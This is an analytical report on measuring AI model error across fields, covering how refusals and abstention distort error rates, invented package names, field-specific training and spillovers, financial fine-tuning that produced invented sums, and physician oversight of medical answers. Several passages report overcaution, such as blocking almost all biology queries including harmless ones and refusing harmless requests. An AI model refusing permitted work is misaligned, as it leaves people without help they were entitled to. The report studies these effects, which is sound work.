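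An outside evaluation followed in August 2026. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions. Most were still too willing to help with related tasks, including creative writing, when the user's distress should have been apparent. Some responses urged the user to seek support but still supplied the harmful material. An evaluation that checks only for a referral would count those responses as successes.

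### How declining changes an error rate

A model abstains when it declines to answer, whether from uncertainty or because of a safety rule. Suppose evaluators ask a model 100 questions in each of two fields, and it knows 60 of the answers in each. In the first field, it answers every question and makes 40 errors. In the second, it declines 30 of the 40 questions it doesn't know and makes 10 errors.

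If *C* is the number of correct answers, *W* the number of wrong ones and *D* the number declined, there are two natural error rates:

errors per question = *W* / (*C* + *W* + *D*)

errors per attempt = *W* / (*C* + *W*)

The table includes two variations on the second field.

| What the model does | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Errors per question | Errors per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
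| Answers everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| Declines 30 questions it does not know | 60 | 10 | 30 | 10% | 14.3% |
| Also declines 10 it does know | 50 | 10 | 40 | 10% | 16.7% |
| Declines 30 at random | 42 | 28 | 30 | 28% | 40% |

The model can correctly answer the same number of questions in both fields. But someone who saw only errors per question would conclude that it was four times as error-prone in the first field, and might credit the second field's raters for the difference. If the model also declines 10 questions in the second field that it could have answered, it becomes less useful, but errors per question stay at 10%. Even refusing questions at random lowers errors per question from 40% to 28%.

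If an evaluator counts refusals as failures, the distortion goes the other way and raises measured error. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, gives two scores that the evaluation company Vals AI recorded for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Claude Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure.

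If the two scores come from the same answers, Opus 4.8 must have supplied correct answers to 37.6% of the questions. Fable 5 itself then answered at most 62.4% of them and got no more than 11% of those wrong. A reader who saw only the lower score would put Fable 5's error rate in science at 44%.

Refusals were concentrated in a few fields, so they have little effect on overall averages. Vals AI's general index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% under the stricter scoring. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) notes that refusals were especially common on questions related to biology and cybersecurity.

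A later version shows how much the scoring rule can change a single result. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), fallback models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks in SRE Bench, a benchmark for site reliability engineering (keeping software services running). The score was 22.90% with that help and 10.69% when assisted tasks counted as failures. These scores equal 60 and 28 completed tasks, so Fable 5.1 completed 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, or 42%. Those 67 may have been easier than the rest, so 42% is not a fair estimate for the whole benchmark either.

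The same change in scoring lowered the result on Vals AI's legal research test only from 55.29% to 54.33%. Under the stricter rule, a comparison between the two fields would partly measure where Anthropic had placed its classifiers.

### Errors in the names of software packages

In programming, answers are easy to check, but the ranking of models still depends on what the evaluator counts. Programmers often install packages of ready-made code by name. Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and an attacker can then publish harmful code under one of those names.

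Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often five models invent package names. He gave each model about 40,000 prompts, half about Python and half about JavaScript, and checked the package names in the answers against the public registries for those languages. He counted a name as missing only if two lookup methods failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Earlier versions of his paper had relied on outdated lists and mistaken some correct code for invented packages. Fixing these problems lowered every model's error rate by about a fifth, so poor checking can inflate measured error even where a simple lookup gives the answer.

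The last column of the table below gives the share of all responses that contain an invented package, divided by the share of prompts the model did not refuse.

| Model | Invented names among packages mentioned | Responses with an invented package | Prompts refused | Non-refused responses with an invented package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.39% |
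| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.69% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.71% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.14% |

GPT-5.4-mini had the highest error rate per package mentioned and the lowest per response. It refused 31.51% of prompts, which accounts for much of the difference, and without these refusals it ranks third of the five models. However, its error rate per mention was not significantly higher than those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, and its rate per response was not significantly lower than Claude Haiku 4.5's.

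The number of packages a model names also affects its measured error. Churilov's totals imply that Claude Sonnet 4.6 named about 1.06 packages per non-refused response, compared with 0.71 for GPT-5.4-mini. Sonnet had a lower error rate per package, but because it named more packages, a larger share of its non-refused responses contained an error.

The study cannot show how much safety tuning contributed. Churilov counted empty replies as refusals and ran GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, and he does not attribute its refusals to safety rules. The prompts it refused may also have differed from those it answered, so nobody can tell from these figures how many packages it would have invented if it had answered them all.

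### When declining is a real improvement

Declining is often the most useful thing a model can do when it doesn't know the answer. A tenant who asks about a legal deadline and gets no answer can look it up, but may miss the deadline if the model gives the wrong date. Both models in the invented example know 60 answers, but one also declines 30 questions it doesn't know, which is a valuable ability that the other lacks.

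The value of that ability depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. If a correct answer earns one point, a declined question earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *c* points, the model that answers everything scores 60 − 40*c*. The one that declines 30 questions it doesn't know scores 60 − 10*c*, which is better for any penalty above zero. The overcautious version, which also declines 10 questions it does know, scores 50 − 10*c* and still beats the model that answers everything whenever *c* exceeds one third. In general, a model should answer a question if its probability of being right is greater than *c* / (1 + *c*). That threshold is 50% when the penalty equals the point gained for a correct answer, and 90% when the penalty is nine times as large.

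Abstention should count as a gain in reliability when the model mostly declines questions it would have got wrong and the errors it avoids outweigh the correct answers it withholds. A fall in errors per question doesn't establish this, because random refusals also lower that rate. A fall in errors per attempted question is better evidence, provided the model hasn't refused all the hard questions along with many it could have answered.

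A model may be right to refuse a dangerous request even when it could answer correctly, so refusals don't measure accuracy. To prevent misuse, Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when Fable 5 launched, including many harmless ones. Evaluators can detect such overreach by pairing harmful requests with similar harmless ones, as Anthropic does for elections. In Anthropic's self-harm tests, Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless requests. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and makes fewer unnecessary refusals. If independent tests confirm both improvements, a general increase in refusals cannot explain them.

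When a model makes fewer errors because it abstains more often, the reason it abstains determines whether the drop is evidence about oversight. The drop reflects raters' judgment if they noticed when the model was bluffing and rewarded it for admitting uncertainty. But a developer can also reduce errors by writing a rule against answering questions on a topic, and that drop is no evidence of whether raters could have told right answers from wrong ones.

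### Which measures to report together

For each field, evaluators should report the shares of questions that the model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined, along with the error rate among attempted questions. Where they can, they should separate refusals due to safety rules from expressions of uncertainty and from empty replies. If a second model can step in, they should report how often it did and the score with and without it. For responses that contain several checkable claims, such as package names, they should report both the error rate per claim and the share of responses with at least one error.

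Evaluations in fields with safety tuning also need to measure unnecessary refusals, because a model could otherwise get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks researchers to measure both harmful compliance and refusals of requests that a model should have helped with, and to check automated graders against human experts.

These measures still do not show what a model knows about the questions it declined. For harmless questions, evaluators can ask again and request a best guess. They can also compare versions of one model with different safeguards. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's benchmark table marks results on which Fable 5 scored slightly below Mythos 5 because of fallbacks. Since the underlying model is the same, those gaps reflect the safeguards rather than a difference in knowledge. Independent evaluators could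 not make this comparison when Fable 5 launched because Anthropic had not released Mythos 5 to the public.

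## How much field-specific training changes error

Developer investment can be a confound only if it changes how many errors a model makes. If extensive training on law did not affect a model's legal errors, unequal investment could not explain why models do worse in some fields than in others. Researchers can study the effect of investment by training copies of one model on different fields and comparing their errors, just as evaluators can compare Fable 5 with Mythos 5 to see the effect of safeguards.

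### Four specialised versions of one model

Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) wanted a cheaper way to update a finished model, but their experiment in *Train Separately, Merge Together* also provides this comparison. They started with a model of 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), already post-trained to converse and follow instructions. From it they made four specialised versions, one each for maths, code, tool use (calling outside software) and safety.

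A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each containing a feed-forward network. Morrison and colleagues added a second feed-forward network to every layer and trained it on the chosen field, leaving the original network unchanged. A small component called a router sets how much each network contributes to processing each fragment of text.

The maths and code versions went through three stages. In mid-training, they learned to predict up to 50 billion further fragments of text, chosen for the field. In supervised fine-tuning, they learned to imitate example answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which programs checked their answers. The tool-use and safety versions had only supervised fine-tuning. The researchers also trained all four on general conversation examples to protect the model's other abilities.

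Finally, the researchers put the original network and the four new ones into a single model. They averaged the shared parts that had changed during training and trained new routers on 5% of the fine-tuning examples. The table gives average benchmark scores out of 100.

| Field | Starting model | Version trained for the field | Versions trained for other fields | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
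| Maths | 23.6 | 55.8 | 21.8–26.9 | 56.2 |
| Code | 11.8 | 50.4 | 15.7–22.1 | 49.9 |
| Tool use | 25.3 | 46.4 | 19.8–21.1 | 45.6 |
| Safety | 51.3 | 94.6 | 75.3–79.1 | 94.0 |

If every point short of a perfect score counts as error, the specialised versions had 42% less error than the starting model in maths, 44% less in code, 28% less in tool use and 89% less in safety. The combined model kept almost all of these gains.

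Some of the improvement may not come from field-specific data. Each version also had an extra network and extra general examples, and the researchers report no version with these additions but without the field's own data. The versions trained for other fields are a rough substitute for that missing comparison. In maths, code and tool use, the specialised version beat all the others by at least 25 points. In safety, the versions trained without the safety data still scored above 75, so that data probably accounts for only 15 to 19 of the 43 points gained. The safety version also scored 88.4 on a benchmark of harmless requests that a model should help with, down from 100 for the starting model.

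These gains required no new human raters. Morrison and colleagues used existing datasets, some written by language models, and programs scored the maths and code attempts. They also retrained a single model on all four fields at once, with and without mid-training. Including mid-training raised the code score from 43.6 to 59.6 and the maths score from 48.7 to 55.9, although nobody judges a model's answers during that stage.

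The choice of data made a large difference within a single field. An earlier code version, with mid-training and fine-tuning on older datasets, scored 29.7. After the same two stages on newer datasets, the score was 49.3. Reinforcement learning then added only 1.1 points, compared with 13.9 in maths. A record that a model went through a particular stage of training would therefore be a poor guide to how far its error had fallen.

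### Losses in other fields

The researchers also repeated the fine-tuning without the general examples. The table shows how each version then scored in every area they tested.

| Tested on | Starting model | Maths data only | Code data only | Tool-use data only | Safety data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 23.6 | 33.6 | 16.2 | 12.3 | 20.9 |
| Code | 11.8 | 22.8 | 50.0 | 6.7 | 16.2 |
| Tool use | 25.3 | 19.7 | 20.5 | 44.9 | 19.7 |
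| Safety | 51.3 | 43.2 | 65.4 | 73.2 | 96.9 |
| Knowledge | 28.5 | 22.1 | 26.0 | 18.6 | 25.2 |
| Reasoning | 29.8 | 23.8 | 25.2 | 20.0 | 24.9 |
| Chat | 48.9 | 15.7 | 26.4 | 21.9 | 19.8 |

Every version scored lower on knowledge, reasoning and chat. Training on tool use alone nearly halved the maths and code scores. It seems to have improved safety, but the score on harmless requests fell from 100 to 62.8, so some of that gain may come only from the model becoming less helpful in general.

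Adding the general examples back reversed most of these losses with little loss in the target field. In maths, the score actually rose, from 33.6 to 41.9. The exception was chat, where all four versions remained at least eight points below the starting model.

The experiment's design may have made the losses worse. Morrison and colleagues trained each new network from the model as it was before post-training, so a network trained only on maths examples had never learned to hold a conversation. A developer who continued training a finished model might see smaller losses. Still, training on one field can increase errors in another, and someone who saw only the results from the second field could easily blame the raters there.

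### Spillovers between fields

A spillover is a change in a model's performance in one field caused by training aimed at another. Yu, Li and colleagues looked for spillovers from programming in *How Code Helps Different Tasks?* (2026). They fine-tuned six models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on 1,706 Python problems with tested solutions, then evaluated them on code, maths and five sets of questions on school science, finance, law and medical calculations.

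The average score on the questions rose for all six models, by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points. But the average code score rose for only three, and Qwen3-4B's fell by 6.5 points. A developer who pays for programming data could therefore get slightly better answers about science but worse programs. The gains on the questions are small, and Yu and colleagues did not test whether they were statistically significant.

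Some of the effects on maths depended on the length limit for answers. Yu and colleagues trained five further versions of each model on larger sets of code problems and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With a limit of 256 tokens (fragments of text), 16 of the 30 versions beat the model they came from. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only six did. The original Qwen2.5 rose from 76.3% to 91.1% with the longer limit and overtook all five of its trained versions. The trained versions wrote shorter answers, so some of their apparent gain in maths may have come only from fitting within the shorter limit.

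Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, compared six fields in which answers can be scored automatically. They took 3,000 problems from each of maths, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program will do) and questions about tables. They trained copies of a model on one field at a time and tested each copy on all six. Scores in maths, code and science improved even when the training came from another field, whereas scores in the other three improved substantially only with training on their own problems. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the model had seen much more maths, code and science in pretraining, so that training on almost any reasoning problems brought out what it already knew.

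In the same study, three models that other researchers had trained mainly on maths and science scored 1% or less on one type of logic puzzle. The model that Cheng and colleagues trained on all six fields scored 39.4%, although all four models had the same starting point. Weak human judgment could not have caused this gap, because a program can check a logic puzzle as reliably as it can check a sum. The scoring gave partial credit, so results that close to zero may mean that the other models also failed to put their answers in the required form. Training on the puzzles could fix that too.

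Later studies confirm that spillovers are uneven. In *Where and What to Reward?*, training on 5,000 competition maths problems raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 58.5% to 82.9%, although those problems included almost no programming. Conversation benefited much less. When another model compared answers, the maths-trained model won 29.9% of the time, while a model trained on chat prompts won 61.2%. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that maths training helped every other field tested, but that training on SQL, a database query language, lowered the maths result by 4.0 points. Those figures are mathematical bounds on performance, which can change differently from accuracy.

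Spillovers make it hard to call one field "invested" and another "neglected". Let *x*ᵢ be the amount of training aimed at field *i*, and *s*ᵢⱼ the change in field *j*'s score for each unit of that training. As a rough approximation,

change in field *j*'s score = *s*₁ⱼ*x*₁ + *s*₂ⱼ*x*₂ + … + *s*ₙⱼ*x*ₙ

A count of the money or examples devoted to field *j* measures only *x*ⱼ. Two fields with no dedicated training look the same by that count but can end up with very different error rates. Programming had no dedicated training in the experiment on competition maths, yet its score rose by 24 points. Chat had none in Morrison and colleagues' maths-only version, and its score fell by 33 points.

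The formula leaves out the choice of training problems, which also affects the size of a spillover. Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of a model on a broad mix of maths problems and another mainly on harder ones. The harder problems raised the score on a difficult maths competition from 15.8% to 21.7%, but that copy scored 73.1% on HumanEval, a test of simple programming, compared with 82.3% for the other. A developer that shifted to harder maths problems could therefore make its model worse at simple programming without changing its code training.

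Developers can also plan for spillovers. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) proposes choosing what to train on next partly by how much training on each field helps with the others, and *CARE-RL* (2026) describes a method for limiting the damage that training on a new field does to existing abilities. If a leading developer uses such methods, some of its spending on maths also goes towards improving its models at physics or accounting.

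### Financial training that produced invented figures

Training a model for a field can also increase its errors in that field. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, to work with financial reports. They trained one version on 1,000 artificial examples of financial writing, and another on those examples plus 500 on financial concepts and 2,000 on calculations. They had each model summarise 240 texts and counted the summaries that included a sum of money not found in the source.

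| Model | Training examples | Summaries with an invented sum |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 5.4% |
| Financial writing | 1,000 | 82.5% |
| Financial writing, larger set | 3,500 | 64.6% |
| Financial writing, concepts and calculations | 3,500 | 90.8% |

In one case, the source gave a 142% rise in a company's data-centre revenue but no sums of money. The original model repeated the 142%. The version trained on financial writing invented revenue of $1.3 billion, growth of 13% and an operating cash flow of $1,038 million. Some figures recurred across summaries, such as "USD 1011 million", which appeared in half of those from the version trained on all three kinds of data. Li and Liu conclude that the models had memorised what a financial summary usually contains and reproduced it regardless of the source.

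The automatic detector's mistakes don't explain the increase. It flagged some sums that the original model had copied correctly, so that model's true rate was probably lower than 5.4%. The clearest comparison comes from 80 artificial texts that contained no sums of money, so any sum in a summary had to be invented. The original model never included one, while the versions with 1,000 examples and with all three kinds of data included one every time. The paper's abstract gives the overall rate for the version with all three kinds of data as 98%, but its results give 90.8%.

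Li and Liu also argue that the calculation examples made the problem worse, since the version trained only on 3,500 examples of financial writing invented figures less often. This argument is less convincing because that version tended to repeat one sentence until it ran out of space, which left it fewer chances to invent anything.

Training a model on 1,000 examples of financial writing raised its score for extracting key points from 3.8 to 4.9 on a five-point scale, but lowered its score for summaries from 4.7 to 1.6. Another version, trained only on calculation examples, got 32% of 50 financial calculations right to within 1%, while the original model got none right. Whether the investment reduced error in finance therefore depends on which task an evaluator chooses.

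Neither difficulty of checking nor lack of training explains this case well. Anyone with the source text could spot an invented revenue figure, and finance had received more training than before. The training examples taught the models to write like financial reports but did not show them when to leave a figure out. A reviewer who tested the summaries during training would probably have noticed the invented figures, so better oversight could have prevented the damage even though difficulty of checking did not cause it.

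More training data therefore does not always reduce error, and the amount a developer spends is a poor measure of effective investment. Yu and colleagues found the same with code. When they trained Llama-3.2 on their full set of 35,974 problems, its average score across all tasks fell from 44.9% to 41.4%, while versions trained on 5,118 problems scored about 44%. However, two of the other five models did best with the full set. *Where and What to Reward?* compares its maths-trained model with one that other researchers had trained on 230,000 prompts, 46 times as many. The model trained on more prompts scored 77.0% on a standard maths test, compared with 79.8% for the paper's own model.

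Researchers need a measure of effective investment that doesn't depend on the errors they are trying to explain. If they measured it by how much error falls, any field with many errors would count as one in which investment had been ineffective, and the investment explanation would be true by definition. They could, for example, train a separate model on the same data and see how much it improves.

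### Larger models and budgets

These experiments used open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and some started from very low scores. Morrison and colleagues' starting model scored 11.8 in code, which left a lot of room for improvement. A leading developer's next million dollars of programming data might achieve much less. Even small models show signs of diminishing returns. *Where and What to Reward?* reports that most of the gains in maths and code came with the first 1,000 prompts. Larger models might also resist the kind of damage Li and Liu found, or might invent figures that are more plausible and harder to detect.

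The studies' budgets were tiny by commercial standards. Cheng and colleagues trained each of their final models for about three days on 160 specialised chips, whereas Anthropic spent billions of dollars on compute and infrastructure in half a year. None of the researchers hired hundreds of doctors or bankers to write training data, so their results provide little evidence about how much that kind of labour changes error.

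Grading was mostly automatic, so the experiments provide limited evidence about fields where answers are hard to judge. The legal and medical questions in Yu and colleagues' study had known answers. Nobody in these studies trained a model to give open-ended legal advice and then asked lawyers to count its mistakes. Training may reduce error much less in such work, because developers cannot easily tell which training examples are good. OpenAI's before-and-after figures for health and comparisons between commercial model versions involve far larger models, but the developers changed several things at once.

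## Medicine, where investment bought better judges

People without medical training cannot reliably tell whether a drug dose is safe or whether chest tightness needs urgent care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people act on medical advice from language models whatever its quality, so patients may not even try to judge it. If a model's errors depended only on how well ordinary raters can judge a field, medicine should be among the worst fields. OpenAI instead reports large reductions in medical errors during a period when it paid physicians to define and judge good answers.

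### How OpenAI uses physicians

Much of this work goes into HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025 for testing models. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians helped build it. OpenAI selected its 5,000 conversations for difficulty. Some were generated artificially, and others were written by people trying to expose a model's weaknesses. Its scoring rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 does the scoring, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

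Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. If a parent asks what to give a feverish two-month-old, a rubric might award 10 points for telling the parent to have the baby seen urgently and 4 for asking how they took the temperature, but deduct 8 for suggesting aspirin. An answer that recommends urgent care and aspirin would earn 2 of a possible 14 points.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians who have reviewed over 700,000 model responses. The company's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, published that January, reported over 600,000 reviews in two years. If each review took five minutes and physicians were paid the $160–185 an hour that Mercor advertised for Irish general practitioners, 700,000 reviews would cost about $10 million. The five minutes is a guess, and the estimate excludes the cost of writing rubrics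 and managing the work. Even several times that amount would be small compared with the billions that leading developers spend on computing.

OpenAI says researchers turn the physicians' feedback into rubrics and other criteria for measuring progress. It is less clear how much of the feedback goes directly into training, as it did when clinicians wrote ideal responses for the October 2025 mental health update. A rubric can affect a model even if developers use it only as a test, because they are likely to keep changes that raise the score.

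### How often physicians agree

HealthBench includes individual physicians' verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. The paper also cites the original HealthBench paper, which reports that physicians agreed with one another 55–75% of the time and that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often. That range is lower than the 77.5% agreement in the 2026 analysis, probably because it comes from a stricter measure that gives the rarer verdict, "not met", as much weight as "met".

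The physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, but much of that agreement could have come from chance, because they marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two people who marked criteria as met at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases (0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.65). By this rough calculation, the physicians' agreement was only a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect. A grading model that matches them is about as reliable as one more doctor, which is a modest standard.

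Replacing unusually harsh or lenient physicians would do little to reduce disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and differences between criteria for 15.8%, while the rest depended on the particular case. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% when the only uncertainty was in medical knowledge and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. A developer could therefore get more consistent judgments by writing clearer test conversations, but the gain would be limited because the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

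Random disagreement need not ruin training. Mistakes that most physicians share would do more damage, and agreement rates cannot reveal them.

### GPT-5's medical errors

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists health, writing and coding as uses in which the company had improved GPT-5. It compares a fast model, gpt-5-main, with GPT-4o, and a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, with o3. On HealthBench Hard, a harder part of the benchmark, the best score rose from 31.6% for o3 to 46.2% for gpt-5-thinking. GPT-4o scored 0.0% and gpt-5-main 25.5%. GPT-4o may still have got some things right, because criteria can deduct points.

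The card also reports three kinds of error separately. The table gives the rates that OpenAI published.

| Type of error | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations in difficult conversations | 15.8% | 3.6% | 12.9% | 1.6% |
| Failure to inform the user properly in a possibly urgent situation | 20.6% | 1.8% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| Failure to allow for local diseases, practice or access to care | 13.7% | 5.3% | 6.2% | 0.0% |

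At least two physicians validated each example behind these figures. This makes the scoring more trustworthy but leaves out cases on which physicians might disagree, so the 1.6% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT invents something when people ask about their health.

GPT-5 made fewer factual errors in other fields too. On prompts typical of ChatGPT use, the share of false factual claims was 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o and 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3. Health hallucinations fell by 77% and 88% in the same two comparisons. Health seems to have improved more than the average subject, as one would expect if the targeted work had helped. But OpenAI measured the two kinds of error on different prompts and in different ways, so the gap is only weak evidence of that.

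The full HealthBench score rose from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 59.8% for o3, according to OpenAI, but o3's rate of health hallucinations was only slightly lower. That rate fell sharply with GPT-5, when OpenAI made reducing hallucinations in general one of its priorities. Some of the improvement in medicine may therefore have come from training that did not involve physicians.

Human judgment was not always the most reliable check, either. OpenAI used a grading model with web access to find factual errors in ordinary conversations, then asked people to assess the same claims independently. The people agreed with the grader 75% of the time. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, the grader tended to have caught more real errors than the people.

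### The 71% fall in flagged responses

In June 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of ChatGPT's health responses with at least one flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. Automated monitors flagged the problems in real conversations. OpenAI did not give the starting rate. A 71% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%. At a billion responses a week, the first would leave 29 million flagged responses and the second 2.9 million.

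The monitors can miss errors and flag correct claims. They may also respond to changes in style. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant, which it released to free users in May, is better at asking for relevant context. A reply that asks a question instead of guessing contains fewer claims to flag.

Even if the 71% figure is accurate, it does not measure how much the physicians contributed. GPT-5.5 Instant differed from earlier models in many ways, and OpenAI did not compare it with a version trained without the physicians' feedback. It also did not report how much flagged problems had fallen in other fields over the same two months, which would have helped to separate the effect of work on health from general progress.

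### Independent tests in 2026

Researchers outside OpenAI have found more errors than the company's own figures suggest, though their results depend heavily on how they ask the questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer service OpenAI launched in January 2026, on triage, or deciding how urgently a patient needs care. They used 60 patient histories in 16 variations each, changing details such as the patient's race or whether a relative played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health chose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring symptoms at home to going to the emergency department. In emergencies, it chose too low a level in 33 of 64 responses, or 52%. It was too cautious in 65% of responses about patients who could have stayed at home.

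All 64 emergency responses came from four histories describing two conditions: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 mistakes. In another 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health never recommended too little urgency. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general.

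One other failure fits neither the oversight nor the investment explanation well. When a 27-year-old reported thoughts of taking a lot of pills, ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis helpline banner in all 16 responses. When the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same history, the banner never appeared. A layperson could spot this inconsistency by comparing the responses, and OpenAI had already enlisted more than 170 clinicians to work on sensitive conversations.

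Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, dispute the 52% figure. The original prompts required a single-letter answer and ruled out clarifying questions. The researchers could not access ChatGPT Health in their region, so they tested other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In one experiment, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for an asthma attack in 4 of 25 responses when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it could write freely.

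Their second experiment used the original histories, and free text made the results look worse. On the four emergency histories, six models recommended too little urgency in 17% of responses with the original prompt and in 50% with free text. All the free-text answers marked as too little urgency had recommended same-day care, which the graders counted as "within 24–48 hours". Many of the free-text answers also told the patient to seek faster help if a particular sign was present. Whether such an answer is an error depends on what the patient does next, which a single-message test cannot measure.

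A physician also re-examined 15 free-text answers on which he or she had disagreed with the answer key or with both grading models. The physician's own choice of urgency fell within the accepted range for only six. The sample was small and deliberately difficult, but for such cases the error rate depends partly on which physicians wrote the key.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.5 in conditions closer to normal use. In July, the researchers put 150 questions about breathing and lung disease to it through its public website. Two respiratory physicians graded the answers against standards an expert panel had set in advance, without knowing which model had written them. The physicians judged 88.0% of the answers acceptable and found major safety errors in 3.3%. ChatGPT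 recommended too little urgency on four of the 50 questions that called for immediate emergency care.

Xiao and colleagues did not test an earlier version of ChatGPT, so their results cannot confirm the improvement OpenAI claims. They also covered only one specialty and deliberately included many emergencies. Models still hallucinate often on the medical questions in HalluHard, a benchmark designed to be difficult. Even so, 88% is much better than one would expect if a model could learn medicine only from people with no medical knowledge.

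### Whether better judges deserve the credit

Medicine refutes the simplest oversight explanation, that poor judgment by ordinary raters is enough to produce high error. Someone who favours that explanation can reply that OpenAI hired physicians instead of depending on ordinary raters, and that better oversight should produce fewer errors.

The investment explanation predicts the same result. We cannot use the record of 700,000 physician reviews to separate the effect of investment from the effect of oversight, because each review is both. If OpenAI had bought the same number of reviews from lay raters, the outcome might have been much worse, but it has not reported that comparison.

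Results on HealthBench Professional, a version of the benchmark for clinical work, are a reason not to give OpenAI's physicians all the credit. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 48.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 47.0. Anthropic may have hired its own medical experts, or general ability may account for most of both scores. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product for medical professionals. That 10.9-point difference is much larger than the 1.9 points separating GPT-5.4 from GPT-5, so the tools and instructions around a model may matter more than several months of further training.

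### When physicians prefer the model's answer

Physicians who wrote their own answers for HealthBench Professional scored only 43.7, despite having unlimited time and access to the web. OpenAI also asked physicians to answer representative health questions without AI. A separate panel of physicians compared those answers with answers from several models, reviewing 3,500 responses. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above the physicians', including on how often they missed a warning sign or left out a request for needed information.

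Physicians can still be useful judges. A doctor who forgets to ask about allergies may notice that another answer asked, so physicians' verdicts could train a model to write better answers than their own. But doctors do not normally write long chat replies, and the panel may have rewarded thoroughness and polish that have little effect on a patient's health. Physicians who miss warning signs when writing their own answers may also miss some when judging other answers.

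Results also depend on how answers are judged. According to OpenAI, as quoted by TechTarget, physicians who tried ChatGPT for Clinicians in their daily work rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate across 6,924 conversations. The same product scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional. The benchmark's tasks may be much harder than a doctor's usual questions, but a physician giving an overall verdict can also approve an answer that leaves out something a detailed rubric would require.

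If its models surpass physicians, OpenAI will not be able to hire a more knowledgeable profession to judge them. It could still give physicians more time, have several of them check each answer against published evidence, or let them use another model to look for mistakes.

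## A causal model of investment, oversight and error

When OpenAI paid physicians to judge medical answers, it invested in medicine and bought better oversight at the same time. In other fields, investment and oversight may be related differently. A developer might neglect a field because its answers are hard to check, or for reasons unrelated to checking, and the same error rates support a different conclusion in each case.

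A study of whether a blood-pressure drug prevents strokes must allow for age, because older people are more likely both to take the drug and to have strokes. Age is therefore a confound. Blood pressure after treatment is a mediator, a factor through which a cause produces part of its effect. Comparing only patients with equal blood pressure after treatment would remove the change through which the drug works. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2020), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, therefore class a common cause as a good control and a mediator as a bad one when the aim is to estimate a cause's whole effect.

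The table lists the arrows that could connect investment, oversight and error, each running from a cause to its effect.

| Arrow | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Market size or legal risk → investment | Developers spend where customers pay most or where mistakes are most dangerous to the company |
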